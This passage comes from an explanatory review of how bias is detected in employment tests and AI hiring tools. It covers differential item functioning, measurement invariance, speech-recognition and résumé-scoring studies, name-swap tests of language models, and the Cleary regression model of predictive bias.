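T is the total score, and G is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. If b₃ is zero, the gap given by b₂ has the same direction at every total score. Otherwise, the gap changes with the total score and may reverse.

Other methods use item response theory, in which a curve shows the chance of a right answer at each level of the construct. The analyst estimates one curve per subgroup and compares them. *Raju's Differential Functioning of Items and Tests (DFIT)*, by Oshima and Morris, explains two methods by the psychologist Nambury Raju for measuring the gap between the curves.

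### Deciding whether DIF is bias

Researchers at first called this work "item bias" research, and some still treat every flagged item as biased. Zumbo reserves "item bias" for DIF caused by a characteristic of the item that is irrelevant to the test's purpose. If the DIF reflects a true difference in the ability of interest, he calls it item impact. Baseball knowledge has nothing to do with answering customers' questions about their bills, so the batting-average item is biased.

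Sometimes the extra skill belongs in the test. Burton and Burton describe College Board science tests that required some mathematics. Women, and minority students other than Asian Americans, had on average taken fewer advanced mathematics courses, and sometimes found the mathematics harder. The test developers avoided such questions where they could, but kept them when the test's specification called for them. An employer whose employees have to read bills could likewise keep an item about reading one, even if it shows DIF.

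Wu and colleagues cite studies in which expert reviewers could not explain why a flagged item showed differential item functioning (DIF). They also argue that an item could be biased without showing DIF, although DIF is commonly considered necessary for bias. Because groups can also differ in motivation and other ways, they recommend matching people on background characteristics before attributing a result to group membership. They demonstrated the matching on mathematics items from an international school survey, comparing two groups that took the test in different languages.

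### Levels of measurement invariance

Factor analysis tests the condition on all the items together. It treats each answer as an imperfect indicator of the construct, with its own intercept, slope (called a loading) and error. The analyst fits this model to the subgroups, then requires more and more of its parts to be equal across subgroups, checking at each step whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

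| Level | What has to be equal across subgroups | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The pattern of which items reflect which construct | The general structure, but no amounts |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relations between the construct and other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Subgroups' average levels of the construct |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Scores of people at the same level, in average and spread |

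The dependability questionnaire has twenty statements, each worth up to five points. Suppose that "I finish work by the agreed date" has a loading of 0.8 in both groups but an intercept of 3.5 in group 1 and 3.2 in group 2, perhaps because people in group 2 are more reluctant to praise themselves. People in group 2 then score an average of 0.3 points lower on this statement than equally dependable people in group 1. If five statements have this gap and the other fifteen have none, group 2's average total is 1.5 points too low.

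The questionnaire would reach the metric level but not the scalar one. A researcher could still compare how strongly dependability relates to lateness in each group, but anyone who compared the groups' average totals would mistake modesty for a lack of dependability. When only a few statements fail, the researcher can let their intercepts differ between groups and compare averages using the other statements.

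Some analysts test loadings and thresholds in a single step. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* describes fitting one model in which loadings and thresholds are equal in both groups and another in which they can differ, then testing whether the second fits significantly better. Thresholds replace intercepts when an item has only a few possible answers.

Even scalar invariance is not enough to satisfy the formula, which requires equally able applicants to have the same distribution of scores across groups, not just the same average. The interview software with weights of 0.4 and 1.0 on recording quality has equal intercepts and slopes, but equally skilled applicants from different groups still have different chances of passing its cut-off.

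### What these tests can miss

Matching on the total score works only if the total is reasonably free from bias. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, describe DIF as items changing their characteristics "relative to each other" when different groups take a test. A fault that affects all the items alike causes no such change. Suppose people in group 2 take the numeracy test on small phone screens, which lower their chance of answering each of the thirty items correctly by ten percentage points. Their totals are three points too low on average. Matching on the total compares them with less able people in group 1, so every item looks about equally hard for both groups.

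Analysts often remove the flagged items, recalculate the total and run the comparison again. This helps if most of the items are sound, but not if the same fault affects the whole test. Factor analysis can't detect a bias that shifts every item in proportion to its loading either, because the result looks exactly like a real difference in the construct. Analysts need information from outside the test to find it. The employer in this example could give a supervised version on identical computers, or assign screen sizes to volunteers at random.

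Statistical significance is also a poor guide to practical importance. With 100,000 matched people in each group, a difference between 50% and 49% correct is clearly significant, but it changes the expected total by only a hundredth of a point. With fifty people in each group, a difference between 60% and 45% is not significant, though it is fifteen times as large. An analyst therefore needs to report the size of DIF as well. The Educational Testing Service multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. It treats a result as negligible if it is between −1 and 1, and as large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The batting-average item scores about −1.6, which is large. This scale describes single items, so the employer still has to calculate their combined effect on the total. Thirty items that each lowered a group's expected score by 0.03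 points would lower its expected total by 0.9.

Item effects can also cancel out. If one item is 0.15 points too hard for group 2 and another is 0.15 points too easy, the expected total is correct, and an employer who uses only the total may have little reason to drop either item. Raju's framework accounts for this by measuring the gap for each item and for the test as a whole.

But the balance depends on the scoring. If a developer trains a model on the answers and the model gives the harder item a weight of 1.5 and the easier one a weight of 0.5, group 2 loses 0.225 points on the harder item, gains 0.075 on the easier one, and ends up 0.15 behind. The balance can also disappear if the employer shortens the test.

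### Why item tests do not transfer to many AI scores

SIOP's 2023 supplement on AI-based assessments cautions that item-level tests do not readily transfer to models with thousands of features that are not indicators of one construct. Hutchinson and Mitchell, in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), draw a closer parallel between test items and model features. They note that scoring a test usually means adding up the item scores, sometimes with weights, which is a simple linear model, so much of the mathematics is directly comparable.

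But a DIF analysis also needs items that reflect the same quality, so that their total can stand in for that quality when the analyst matches people. The twenty dependability statements meet this requirement. A résumé model might use years of experience, the number of times the word "team" appears, and hundreds of numbers from a language model, and the sum of these doesn't measure any single quality. Matching people on the model's own score would not help either, because that score is what the analyst wants to check.

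Tay and colleagues trace the problem to the purpose of the models. Factor analysis and item response theory relate answers to an unobserved construct, whereas a machine-learning model predicts a recorded label, often from many more inputs than there are people in the training data.

A difference in one feature also shows little about bias in the score. If equally skilled groups differ by 0.5 in speaking rate and the model gives speaking rate a weight of 0.01, the effect on the score is 0.005. In some models, a feature has no fixed weight because its effect depends on other features. Tay and colleagues give the example of a high-pitched voice that predicts extraversion only when the person also speaks loudly. An analysis of pitch alone would miss a group difference that depends on the combination.

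An analyst who tests 5,000 features at the usual 5% significance level will flag about 250 by chance, even if none of them behaves differently across groups. A stricter level reduces these false alarms but makes real effects harder to find.

Some AI scores have parts that resemble test items. If software gives a separate communication score to each of six interview answers, an analyst can treat the six scores as items and check them for DIF. This would show whether one question is unusually hard for a subgroup, but not whether the software misjudges that subgroup's speech in every answer. *Test Fairness in the New Generation of Large‐Scale Assessment* covers an equivalent of DIF for the features used in automated scoring of test responses. Called "differential feature functioning", it compares a feature's values across subgroups among people matched on their score. It is most useful when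 the features are few and have a clear meaning, such as the rate of grammatical errors.

For most other models, researchers instead compare the final scores of people from different subgroups who have the same ground-truth value, such as the same rating from human interviewers. This method replaces the construct, which cannot be observed, with another fallible measurement.

### Sensitivity review

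In a sensitivity review, people with varied backgrounds read the materials and look for content that might disadvantage or offend a subgroup. ETS lists these fairness reviews, item-writing guidelines and DIF analyses as separate ways to keep bias out of test materials. The review requires no applicant data, so a developer can do it before anyone takes the test, or when a subgroup is too small for a statistical comparison. A reviewer who knows nothing about baseball would probably notice the batting-average item at once.

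With an AI assessment, reviewers can still read the interview questions and game instructions and try the software on an old phone. They can also examine any named features the model uses. If it scores applicants higher for belonging to a particular sports club, for example, reviewers should ask who joins such clubs.

They can't see how much a feature changes the scores, or how thousands of features work together. Reading an interview question does not reveal that a speech recogniser makes more errors with one accent than another. Finding that out requires comparing the transcripts or final scores of equally skilled speakers with different accents.

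## Measurement bias in machine-scored interviews, résumés and profiles

The framework for machine-learning measurement bias that Tay and colleagues published in 2022 compares people with the same ground truth, such as the same average rating from several interviewers, instead of the same level of the construct. The condition for measurement invariance then becomes

p(Ŷ | Y, g) = p(Ŷ | Y)

where Ŷ is the model's score, Y is the ground truth and g is the subgroup.

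Tay and colleagues count it as measurement bias when software predicts different scores for subgroups with equal ground truth, or when its predictions are less accurate for one subgroup than for another. Suppose the ground truth is the scores of trained raters, who gave 4 points out of 5 for communication to a hundred applicants in each of two subgroups. The software shows the first kind of bias if it gives the first hundred an average of 3.9 and the second hundred an average of 3.5. It shows the second kind if both averages are 3.9, but the first group's scores are all within half a point of that figure and the second group's range from 2.8 to 5.

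### Four ways to test a trained model

The most direct test for measurement bias compares the machine scores of people from different subgroups who have the same ground-truth rating. It has to be repeated at several rating levels, because the gap between subgroups can change direction from one level to another and may be zero at the one an analyst chooses. This requires a large sample. A subgroup of 120 applicants spread over nine half-point levels has about 13 people per level, and usually fewer at the top, where employers often set their cut-offs. Analysts can merge levels into wider bands, but each band then includes people with different ratings.

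An analyst can instead compare whole distributions. One way is to draw a sample from each subgroup so that the ratings have the same mean and variance, then check whether the software's scores do too. Suitable samples are hard to assemble, and the matched people may not resemble the real applicants. Another way is to skip the matching and check whether the software enlarges or shrinks the gap in the ratings. With this method, inaccuracy alone can look like bias. If the subgroups' mean ratings differ by 0.4 standard deviations, and the software's scores correlate 0.5 with the ratings within each subgroup, a model that treats both subgroups identically will show a gap of only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. Both methods can also miss a bias that favors one subgroup at the low end of the scale and the other at the high end.

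An analyst can compare accuracy across subgroups without matching people, for example by calculating the correlation between scores and ratings in each subgroup. But correlations also depend on how much the ratings vary within a subgroup. Suppose the software's score equals the rating plus random error with a variance of 1 in both subgroups. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.45, even though the software's typical error is the same size in both groups.

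The remaining option is a regression that predicts the software's score from the rating, the subgroup and the product of the two, much like the logistic regression for DIF. It uses all the data at once, but it can miss a real difference when a subgroup is small or has a narrow range of ratings.

### Agreement with a fallible label

All four tests treat the label as correct, so passing them shows that a model agrees with the raters, who may be wrong. Suppose interviewers rate people in group 2 too low by 0.3 points because of their accents. A model that copies the ratings exactly passes every test, because people with the same rating get the same score in both groups. If a model instead ignored accents and judged everyone correctly, it would fail, because at equal ratings it would score people in group 2 higher than those in group 1 by 0.3 points.

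Tay and colleagues accept that ground truth has "all the limitations of regular data", and they list it first among the possible sources of bias. They advise testing the label before testing the model. If the label is a questionnaire score, developers can use the established methods for measurement invariance. If it comes from observers, developers can train them and average the ratings of several people from different backgrounds. Tay and colleagues reject the broader objection that no label can ever be shown to be good enough, because that objection would rule out every psychological comparison between groups. Their reply is a fair defense of carefully made labels, but it offers little support to an employer whose only label is whatever supervisors happened to write down.

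*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) combines six studies of selection systems that organisations were using. One study covered 7,017 answers from more than 6,000 applicants to over 50 organisations. Two trained experts scored each answer for customer service on a five-point scale and discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. Agreement between software and human scores is more informative when the human scores are made this carefully. Koenig and colleagues conclude from the six studies that software can score written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as human judges, with little or no adverse impact. But low adverse impact only means that groups were selected at similar rates, which doesn't show that equally skilled applicants from different groups received equal scores.

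Once the label is sound, the framework covers the steps that lead from the person to the score. People use a platform, such as a social network or a video interview, and behave in certain ways on it. Software turns that behaviour into features, and a model weights them. A fault at an early step carries over into later ones, so Tay and colleagues recommend checking the steps in order.

### The platform

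A platform shows only part of a person, and perhaps not the same part for every subgroup. Tay and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn, which older working adults use more than other large social networks. Younger people may not yet have a settled work identity. A model trained to predict general personality from LinkedIn pages could then perform differently across age groups even if their personalities are the same. Developers can check for this by asking people to describe their personality as it appears on the platform, then comparing these descriptions across subgroups with the same general personality scores.

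Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, compared the scores that the same people received from different platforms. They studied two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality traits from text and let employers rank candidates on them. Both products report the four DiSC traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness), although DiSC's website advises against using its scores to screen job applicants. The researchers recruited 94 people with an average age of 26. Of these, 89 supplied a résumé and 92 a LinkedIn page.

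Crystal and Humantic AI both let an employer compare a candidate scored from a résumé with one scored from LinkedIn. Following a standard psychometrics textbook, Rhea and colleagues took a correlation of 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals. The correlations between Crystal's scores from the two sources ranged from 0.23 for dominance to 0.53 for influence. For Humantic AI, they ranged from −0.31 to 0.30 among the 27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn.

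Two scores that disagree this much cannot both be good measures of the same trait. Either the résumé score misses something, the LinkedIn score picks up something irrelevant, or both, and finding out which would require an independent measure of personality. The study does not show bias against a subgroup, which would require one subgroup to rely more on one source and the source to shift average scores. Humantic AI's averages for dominance and extraversion did shift with the source, but Crystal's averages did not change significantly.

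### How people express the quality

People with equal amounts of a quality can show it differently. A review cited by Tay and colleagues found that women smile and nod more than men in job interviews. If a model treats smiling as a sign of friendliness, a woman will outscore an equally friendly man. To check for this, human observers can count how often men and women with the same friendliness rating smile. Observers can check only a few behaviours this way, and a developer may decide to drop the ones that differ between men and women.

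The wording of answers can also bias scores. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models evaluate simulated interviews of ten questions. Each question had two answers with equivalent content, one confident and one hedged. Over 20 runs per condition for each model, the models consistently preferred the confident version.

Because the content was the same, the penalty for hedging is contamination if the score is supposed to reflect knowledge or experience. It then becomes measurement bias against any subgroup whose members hedge more than equally able people in other groups. If the employer wants to measure confident speaking, however, the wording is part of the construct.

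*Invisible Filters* (2025), by Rao and colleagues, compared real interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored the Indian transcripts lower. According to the summary in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), a significant gap remained after the researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region, and they attributed it to linguistic features.

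The swap makes it unlikely that the models were reacting to those stated details. The remaining score difference does not by itself show contamination, because the two sets of candidates may have given answers of different quality. To show contamination, a researcher would need Indian and British answers that competent judges had rated as equally good. The judges would have to come from more than one country to avoid building the same preference into the ratings.

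### How software computes features

The same behaviour can also produce different measurements. If someone has a slow connection, software may count the lag in the video as hesitation. Many systems chain several models together. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, a second model rates how positive the text is, and a third uses that rating to predict personality. An error in the first step then distorts the input to every later step. Even a simple list of positive and negative words can be biased, because its ratings come from people. Tay and colleagues mention one widely used list whose raters were all students in an introductory psychology course at a single university.

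Speech recognition is the best-documented case. In 2020, researchers tested five systems on thousands of speech samples averaging 15 seconds. The systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*. In November 2025, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*, major systems were still making far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones, and some companies were using such software to transcribe and analyse interview answers.

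Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether bias in speech recognition also biases interview scores. They transcribed each of two sets of mock video interviews (1,014 and 414 people) five ways, once by hand and four times by automatic speech recognition. They then trained and tested scoring models on each version of the transcripts. The comparisons covered people who spoke English as a second language, people of colour, Black interviewees separately, and men and women.

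The commercial recognisers were significantly less accurate for some subgroups in nearly all the comparisons, but the interview scores showed no meaningful measurement bias. Hickman and colleagues tested whether the models' scores correlated equally well with the observed scores in each subgroup, and whether the models changed the gaps between subgroups' averages. Both tests are part of Tay and colleagues' framework and have the same limits. If the observed scores already penalised an accent, a model could repeat the penalty and still pass both tests.

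Bias in the transcripts largely did not carry over to the scores, plausibly because long answers contain a lot of redundant evidence. A model that reads several hundred words can lose a tenth of them without much change in its score, provided that the errors do not fall on the words that matter most. A system that asks for one-sentence answers, or looks for particular technical terms, is more vulnerable to transcription errors. The study therefore gives good reason not to infer biased scores from biased transcripts, but its result may not hold for every tool that uses speech recognition.

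Scores can also be wrongly high. Rhea and colleagues cite a report of an automated phone interview that gave high scores for "English competency" to a candidate who was speaking German or Chinese. A score that can be high when the candidate's answers contain no English is a poor measure of English competency.

A legal complaint from March 2025 concerns speech recognition for deaf speakers, a group that these studies did not compare. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other organisations brought it against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit. To apply for a promotion, she had to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform. The complaint alleged that Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and that automated speech recognition tends to work badly for deaf speakers. Intuit turned her down for the promotion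 and, according to the complaint, advised her to practise active listening.

Both companies rejected the allegations. Intuit said that it offers reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment in the interview. If HireVue is right, there was no machine score to be biased, although missing captions could still have prevented the applicant from showing her ability. If the complaint is right, speech and hearing contaminated the score. The allegations alone do not establish a score difference or its cause.

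Features extracted from written documents can also depend on irrelevant details such as file format. Rhea and colleagues submitted the same résumés to Crystal as PDF files and as plain text. The two sets of scores correlated 0.82 for dominance, 0.83 for influence, 0.92 for steadiness and 0.91 for conscientiousness, so dominance and influence fell below the minimum of 0.90. Humantic AI's scores were much more consistent between PDF files and Word documents, with correlations of at least 0.98.

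File format has nothing to do with personality, so Crystal's result is a clear case of contamination. The contamination is also systematic, since Crystal gave identical scores when the researchers resubmitted the same text immediately and a month later. Average scores hardly differed between formats, so a company that checked only averages would have missed the changes in individual candidates' rankings. The correlations between formats for steadiness and conscientiousness were below 0.90 among the 33 women and among the 56 people whose main language was English. Those groups are small, and the study did not match people on personality, so it does not establish that the format puts any subgroup at a disadvantage.

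Adding a link to the person's LinkedIn page at the top of a résumé changed Humantic AI's scores substantially. Scores with and without the link had a correlation of 0.08 for extraversion and no higher than 0.69 for any trait. The researchers scored the two versions about four months apart, which might explain some of the change, but is unlikely to explain most of it, because scores for identical résumés a month apart had correlations of at least 0.96.

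Further tests pointed to the cause. When Humantic AI found an email address and a LinkedIn link in one document, it stored the connection and took information from LinkedIn. When the researchers later submitted pages containing only the email address, the software returned the same personality scores as before. In one case, it had connected a participant's LinkedIn page to the email address of one of the participant's references. The score was contaminated because it depended on an irrelevant link, and deficient because it did not reflect the résumé the software was supposed to assess.

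### How the model weights features

Good features can still produce bias if the model uses them differently for different subgroups. Tay and colleagues regard separate models for men and women as biased measurement, even when the scores show no gap, because the models score the two sexes by different rules. They admit that this is debatable, since men and women may use different words to express the same trait, and a separate model for each sex might then measure it more accurately. They ask developers who use different models to justify the choice. Separate models may also be illegal in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting test scores by sex or race.

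A single model can have a similar effect if the training data are uneven. Suppose men in the training data average 0.5 points higher than women on rated conscientiousness, and the content of an answer reflects the rating with as much noise as signal. The model that best reproduces the ratings then gives half of the weight to the content and half to the average for the speaker's sex, which it can infer from the pitch of the voice:

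Score = 0.5 × content + 0.5 × average for the speaker's sex

A man and a woman with the same rating receive scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points apart, even if every rating was correct. Tay and colleagues recommend training on subgroups with matched ratings, so that using pitch in this way no longer improves the model's predictions. They describe a related problem in a résumé-screening tool that Amazon had scrapped by 2018. The company trained the tool on data that reflected a mostly male workforce of programmers, and the tool favoured men.

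Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, applied the matching to video interviews. They recorded 733 people, mainly university students, answering six questions for an imaginary team-leader job. At least three trained research assistants rated how hireable each person seemed. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with almost identical distributions of ratings, and trained separate models on words, tone of voice, facial expression and movement, and all of these combined. They repeated the training 100 times, dividing the data differently each time.

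| Features | Correlation with ratings | Women's correlation minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| All combined | 0.46 | 0.09 |

Adding voice and facial data to the words improved accuracy by only 0.01 and roughly doubled the accuracy gap between women and men. The models were more accurate for women, which means that women's scores followed the ratings more closely, not necessarily that they were higher. Under the framework, unequal accuracy at equal ground truth is measurement bias.

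The gap was above zero in all 100 runs of the combined model, but those runs reused the same 524 people, and Booth and colleagues note that the variation between runs understates the real uncertainty. By the usual formula for comparing two correlations, a gap of 0.09 between groups of 262 is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the gap of 0.15 for facial features is about 1.8. A new sample could easily give a smaller gap or none.

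They also counted who would pass if an employer took the top 10% of scores. By the raters' scores, equal shares of men and women would have passed. With the facial model, the less successful sex passed at an average of 0.52 times the rate of the other, compared with 0.76 for the combined model and 0.87 for words. Choosing 52 people at random from two equal groups would give an average ratio of about 0.82, not 1, because the lower pass rate is always divided by the higher. The figure for words is therefore no sign of bias, and only the facial model falls far below the ratio expected by chance.

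To find the source of the gap, Booth and colleagues removed the features that best revealed a person's gender, ten at a time, until a model could no longer predict gender from the rest. With the remaining features, the combined model's accuracy gap disappeared and its correlation with the ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.38. This suggests that gender-related features contaminated the model's scores, although some of those features evidently carried useful information too. The researchers also tried rescaling every feature separately for men and women, which left the accuracy gap at 0.10. This is within-group norming, the kind of adjustment that US law forbids.

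For a language model that reads a whole profile, nobody can list the weights, but researchers can estimate them from the outside. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses a regression for this purpose. With one feature, it reduces to

Score = α + θG + βx + φxG + ε

where x might be years of experience and G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for others. The coefficient β is what a year of experience adds for the reference group, and φ is how much more or less it adds for the other. If a year adds 2 points for men and 1.5 for women, φ is −0.5. Such a result would mean that the model values the same experience differently depending on who has it. This test needs no ground truth, but for the same reason it says nothing about whether 2 points is a sensible reward for a year of experience in the first place.

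### Language models and swapped names

A simpler way to examine a language model, which requires no ratings or other labels, is to change only the name on a résumé. Any systematic change in the score must then come from the name, and since a name is not a qualification, such a change shows contamination. Researchers have long used the same design to study human recruiters, and *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) is a recent example of its use on language models.

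*Bias in the Tails* (2026) paired 1,073 synthetic résumés for 232 job titles with real job advertisements and varied the race and gender suggested by the names. Language models then wrote almost a million summaries of the kind a recruiter might read. The study analyzed each summary's evaluative wording separately from the facts it took from the résumé, and found that the names mainly affected the evaluative wording. A recruiter might therefore check a summary against the résumé and find every fact correct, even though the name had made the description more or less flattering. The bias is in the summary, and its effect on hiring depends on how recruiters or software use that text.

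The direction of the name effect has varied between studies. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that earlier studies had found bias against minority groups. When its researchers held qualifications constant and changed only the demographic signals, the models they tested selected White men least often. The differences did not shrink steadily as models got larger. They were particularly noticeable for Claude Sonnet 4 and almost absent for GPT-5. The researchers suggest that developers may have over-corrected for the earlier bias. For a sales job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed. An employer therefore cannot rely on test results from a different model, or even from the same model for a different job.

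The same study also let models decline to choose between candidates. A valid screener has no grounds for preferring one equally qualified candidate over another, but the models did poorly at declining in such cases. A model that picks one anyway must base the choice on something other than qualifications. If its picks are spread evenly across subgroups, selection rates will look equal even though many individual choices have no basis.

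The main limit of name-swapping is that a screener can pass the test even if its scores are worthless or biased against applicants from some subgroups. A screener that ranked résumés by word count would pass because it would give a résumé the same score under any name, but its scores would be worthless. Bias can also go undetected because applicants from different subgroups may differ in where they studied, which clubs they joined, how they describe their work and whether they took years off to raise children. A model can mark down equally able people for any of these differences without reacting to their names.

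Studies of unaltered applications include all those differences, but qualifications may differ too. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with Match Score, a model built for hiring. The researchers divided each subgroup's rate of favourable scores by that of the most favoured subgroup. By race, the lowest ratio was 0.96 for Match Score and 0.81 for DeepSeek R1, the best of the language models. For combinations of race and gender, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 0.62. The researchers attributed the disparities to bias inherent in the language models, but the ratios show only a difference in scores, because they do not compare equally qualified people.

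Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, came closer to such a comparison by using a measure of gender balance that takes candidates' qualifications into account. They analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Lists that recruiters compiled by hand were more balanced than lists from the portal's matching model. Lists were most balanced when recruiters looked at the model's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. But recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the suggestions, so the jobs for which they did may have differed from the rest.

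This too is a difference in selection rates, and it is evidence of measurement bias only to the extent that the definition of a qualified candidate is right. The portal trained its model on whether candidates responded favourably when recruiters contacted them. It has no record of which of them employers hired, so its data cannot show whether the people the model ranked highest would have done the job better.

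## Predictive bias: systematic errors about later performance

To test for predictive bias, researchers need records of how people performed after they were hired, which the Danish job portal lacked. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) quotes SIOP's *Principles*, which defines this bias as "systematic under- or overprediction of criterion performance" for people in groups that differ in ways irrelevant to performance.

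### The Cleary model

The standard method comes from the psychologist T. Anne Cleary, who in 1968 studied how well admissions tests predicted the grades of Black and white students at three colleges. On her definition, a test is biased for a subgroup if predictions from the common regression line are consistently too high or too low for its members. Analysts now usually check this by fitting the equation

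Performance = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG + e

where X is the score, G is 0 for people in group 1 and 1 for people in group 2, and e is the part of performance that the equation does not explain. Group 1's expected performance is b₀ at a score of zero and rises by b₁ with each point. The coefficient b₂ is the difference between the groups' expected performance at a score of zero, and b₃ is how much more or less each extra point adds for group 2. At any score X, group 2's expected performance therefore differs from group 1's by b₂ + b₃X. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the same line fits both groups and the score has no predictive bias.

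*Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) describes the usual order of the tests. The analyst first compares the full equation with one that contains only the score. If adding G and XG explains significantly more of the variation in performance, the groups' lines differ. The analyst then removes XG from the full equation to see whether the slopes differ, and compares the equation without XG to the score-only equation to see whether the intercepts differ.

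### How different lines become wrong predictions

In a hypothetical example, two equal-sized groups both average 50 on a test, and supervisors rate their performance from 1 to 5. The line predicting ratings from test scores (X) is 1.0 + 0.04X for group 1 and 0.8 + 0.04X for group 2, so the lines are parallel and group 2's is lower. A common line fitted to both groups runs midway between them. At a score of 50, it predicts a rating of 2.9 for everyone, but people in group 1 average 3.0 and people in group 2 average 2.8. The common line overpredicts group 2's ratings by 0.1 at every score and underpredicts group 1's by the same amount. If group 2's line were higher, the common line would underpredict group 2's ratings.

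The errors can differ in size. If group 2 made up a tenth of the employees, the common line would lie close to group 1's line, overpredicting group 2's performance by 0.18 and underpredicting group 1's by 0.02. The *Standards* allows analysts either to compare the groups' lines or to measure each group's deviations from the common line. The second approach shows the errors an employer would make with a single prediction rule.

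Suppose the groups are again equal in size and in the spread of their scores, but group 2's line is 2.0 + 0.02X, which is flatter than group 1's and crosses it at a score of 50.

| Score | Group 1's average rating | Group 2's average rating | Common line's prediction | Error for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 too low |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | None |
| 70 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 too high |

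Across all applicants, the errors for group 2 average to zero. But an employer that hires high scorers will overpredict the performance of the people it hires from group 2.

In this example b₂ is +1.0. This is the gap at a score of zero, which nobody gets, so it doesn't show that group 2 has a large advantage. Analysts often avoid this problem by first subtracting the average score from everyone's score. The new b₂ is the gap at the average score, and that gap is zero in this example.

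### Different slopes and different correlations

A test has differential validity if its scores correlate more strongly with performance in one group than in another. This is not the same as predictive bias, because the slope also depends on how much scores and performance vary:

slope = correlation × SD(performance) / SD(score)

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose one line, with a slope of 0.04, fits both groups, and ratings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 in group 1 and 5 in group 2, the correlation is 0.62 in group 1 and 0.37 in group 2. The test has differential validity but no predictive bias. The reverse can also happen, since two groups with parallel lines at different heights can have exactly the same correlation.

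In one comparison from a 1999 study by Rotundo and Sackett, the group with the lower correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings had the slightly steeper regression line. The study used records for the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that the US Employment Service gave to job seekers. The correlation was 0.15 for 17,020 white workers and 0.14 for 6,296 African American workers. The standard deviations that Aguinis and colleagues report give slopes of 0.158 for white workers and 0.161 for African American workers.

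### The record for conventional tests

Correlations between test scores and performance tend to differ by race. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests* (Berry, Clark and McClure, 2011) pooled studies of cognitive tests from employment, education and the military, and found average correlations of 0.33 for white test takers, 0.30 for Hispanic test takers and 0.24 for Black test takers. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter of a National Academies report on the General Aptitude Test Battery, gives smaller correlations that differ in the same direction. In the two job families with thousands of Black workers, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.12 for Black workers, compared with 0.19 and 0.20 for nonminority workers.

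Studies comparing groups' regression lines have usually found little difference in slopes. Where intercepts differed, the common line typically overpredicted the performance of Black and Hispanic workers. The 2003 edition of the *Principles* summarised the research on cognitive tests this way. According to Aguinis and colleagues, researchers reached similar conclusions about personality tests, and about minority groups in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa. If the performance measures are fair, overprediction means an employer using one line for everyone expects somewhat more from minority applicants than they later achieve.

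Data from college admissions are much more extensive. Mattern and Patterson, researchers at the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, published results in 2013 for more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. The common line consistently overpredicted Black students' grades.

The findings for women differ between hiring and college admissions. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review of 85 years of hiring research reported that cognitive tests usually had no predictive bias for women or minorities. In college admissions, studies have consistently found that tests underpredict women's grades. A test can therefore overpredict one disadvantaged group's performance and underpredict another's.

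The general pattern for race also has exceptions. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* reports on 972 workers at a clothing manufacturer who took the General Aptitude Test Battery. The study used objective measures of performance instead of supervisors' ratings. Test scores correlated more strongly with performance for Black workers than for white ones, and a common cut-off would have underpredicted the performance of Black applicants. Results from one workplace cannot overturn the general pattern, but because of such exceptions an employer should not assume that its own test fits the pattern.

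### Could the record be a statistical artefact?

Aguinis and colleagues argued that the usual method could have produced much of this record. They simulated almost 16 billion samples with known differences between groups and ran the standard tests on them. The tests often missed real slope differences, and they tended to overestimate intercept differences in favour of the minority group or detect them where none existed.

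Slope differences are easy to miss because most studies have too little statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The median sample was 68 people in one review of validation studies from 1954 to 1969, and 113 in another covering 1983 to 1994. Power falls further when one group is much smaller than the other. A study with 900 people in one group and 100 in the other has about the same power as one with 180 in each.

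Range restriction makes differences between the lines even harder to detect. Employers usually have performance records only for the people they hired, whose scores cover a narrower range than those of all applicants. In the example with crossing lines, if a company hired only people with scores from 50 to 60, the lines would be at most 0.2 points apart in its data. Unreliable performance ratings also hide differences, because they scatter people more widely around both lines.

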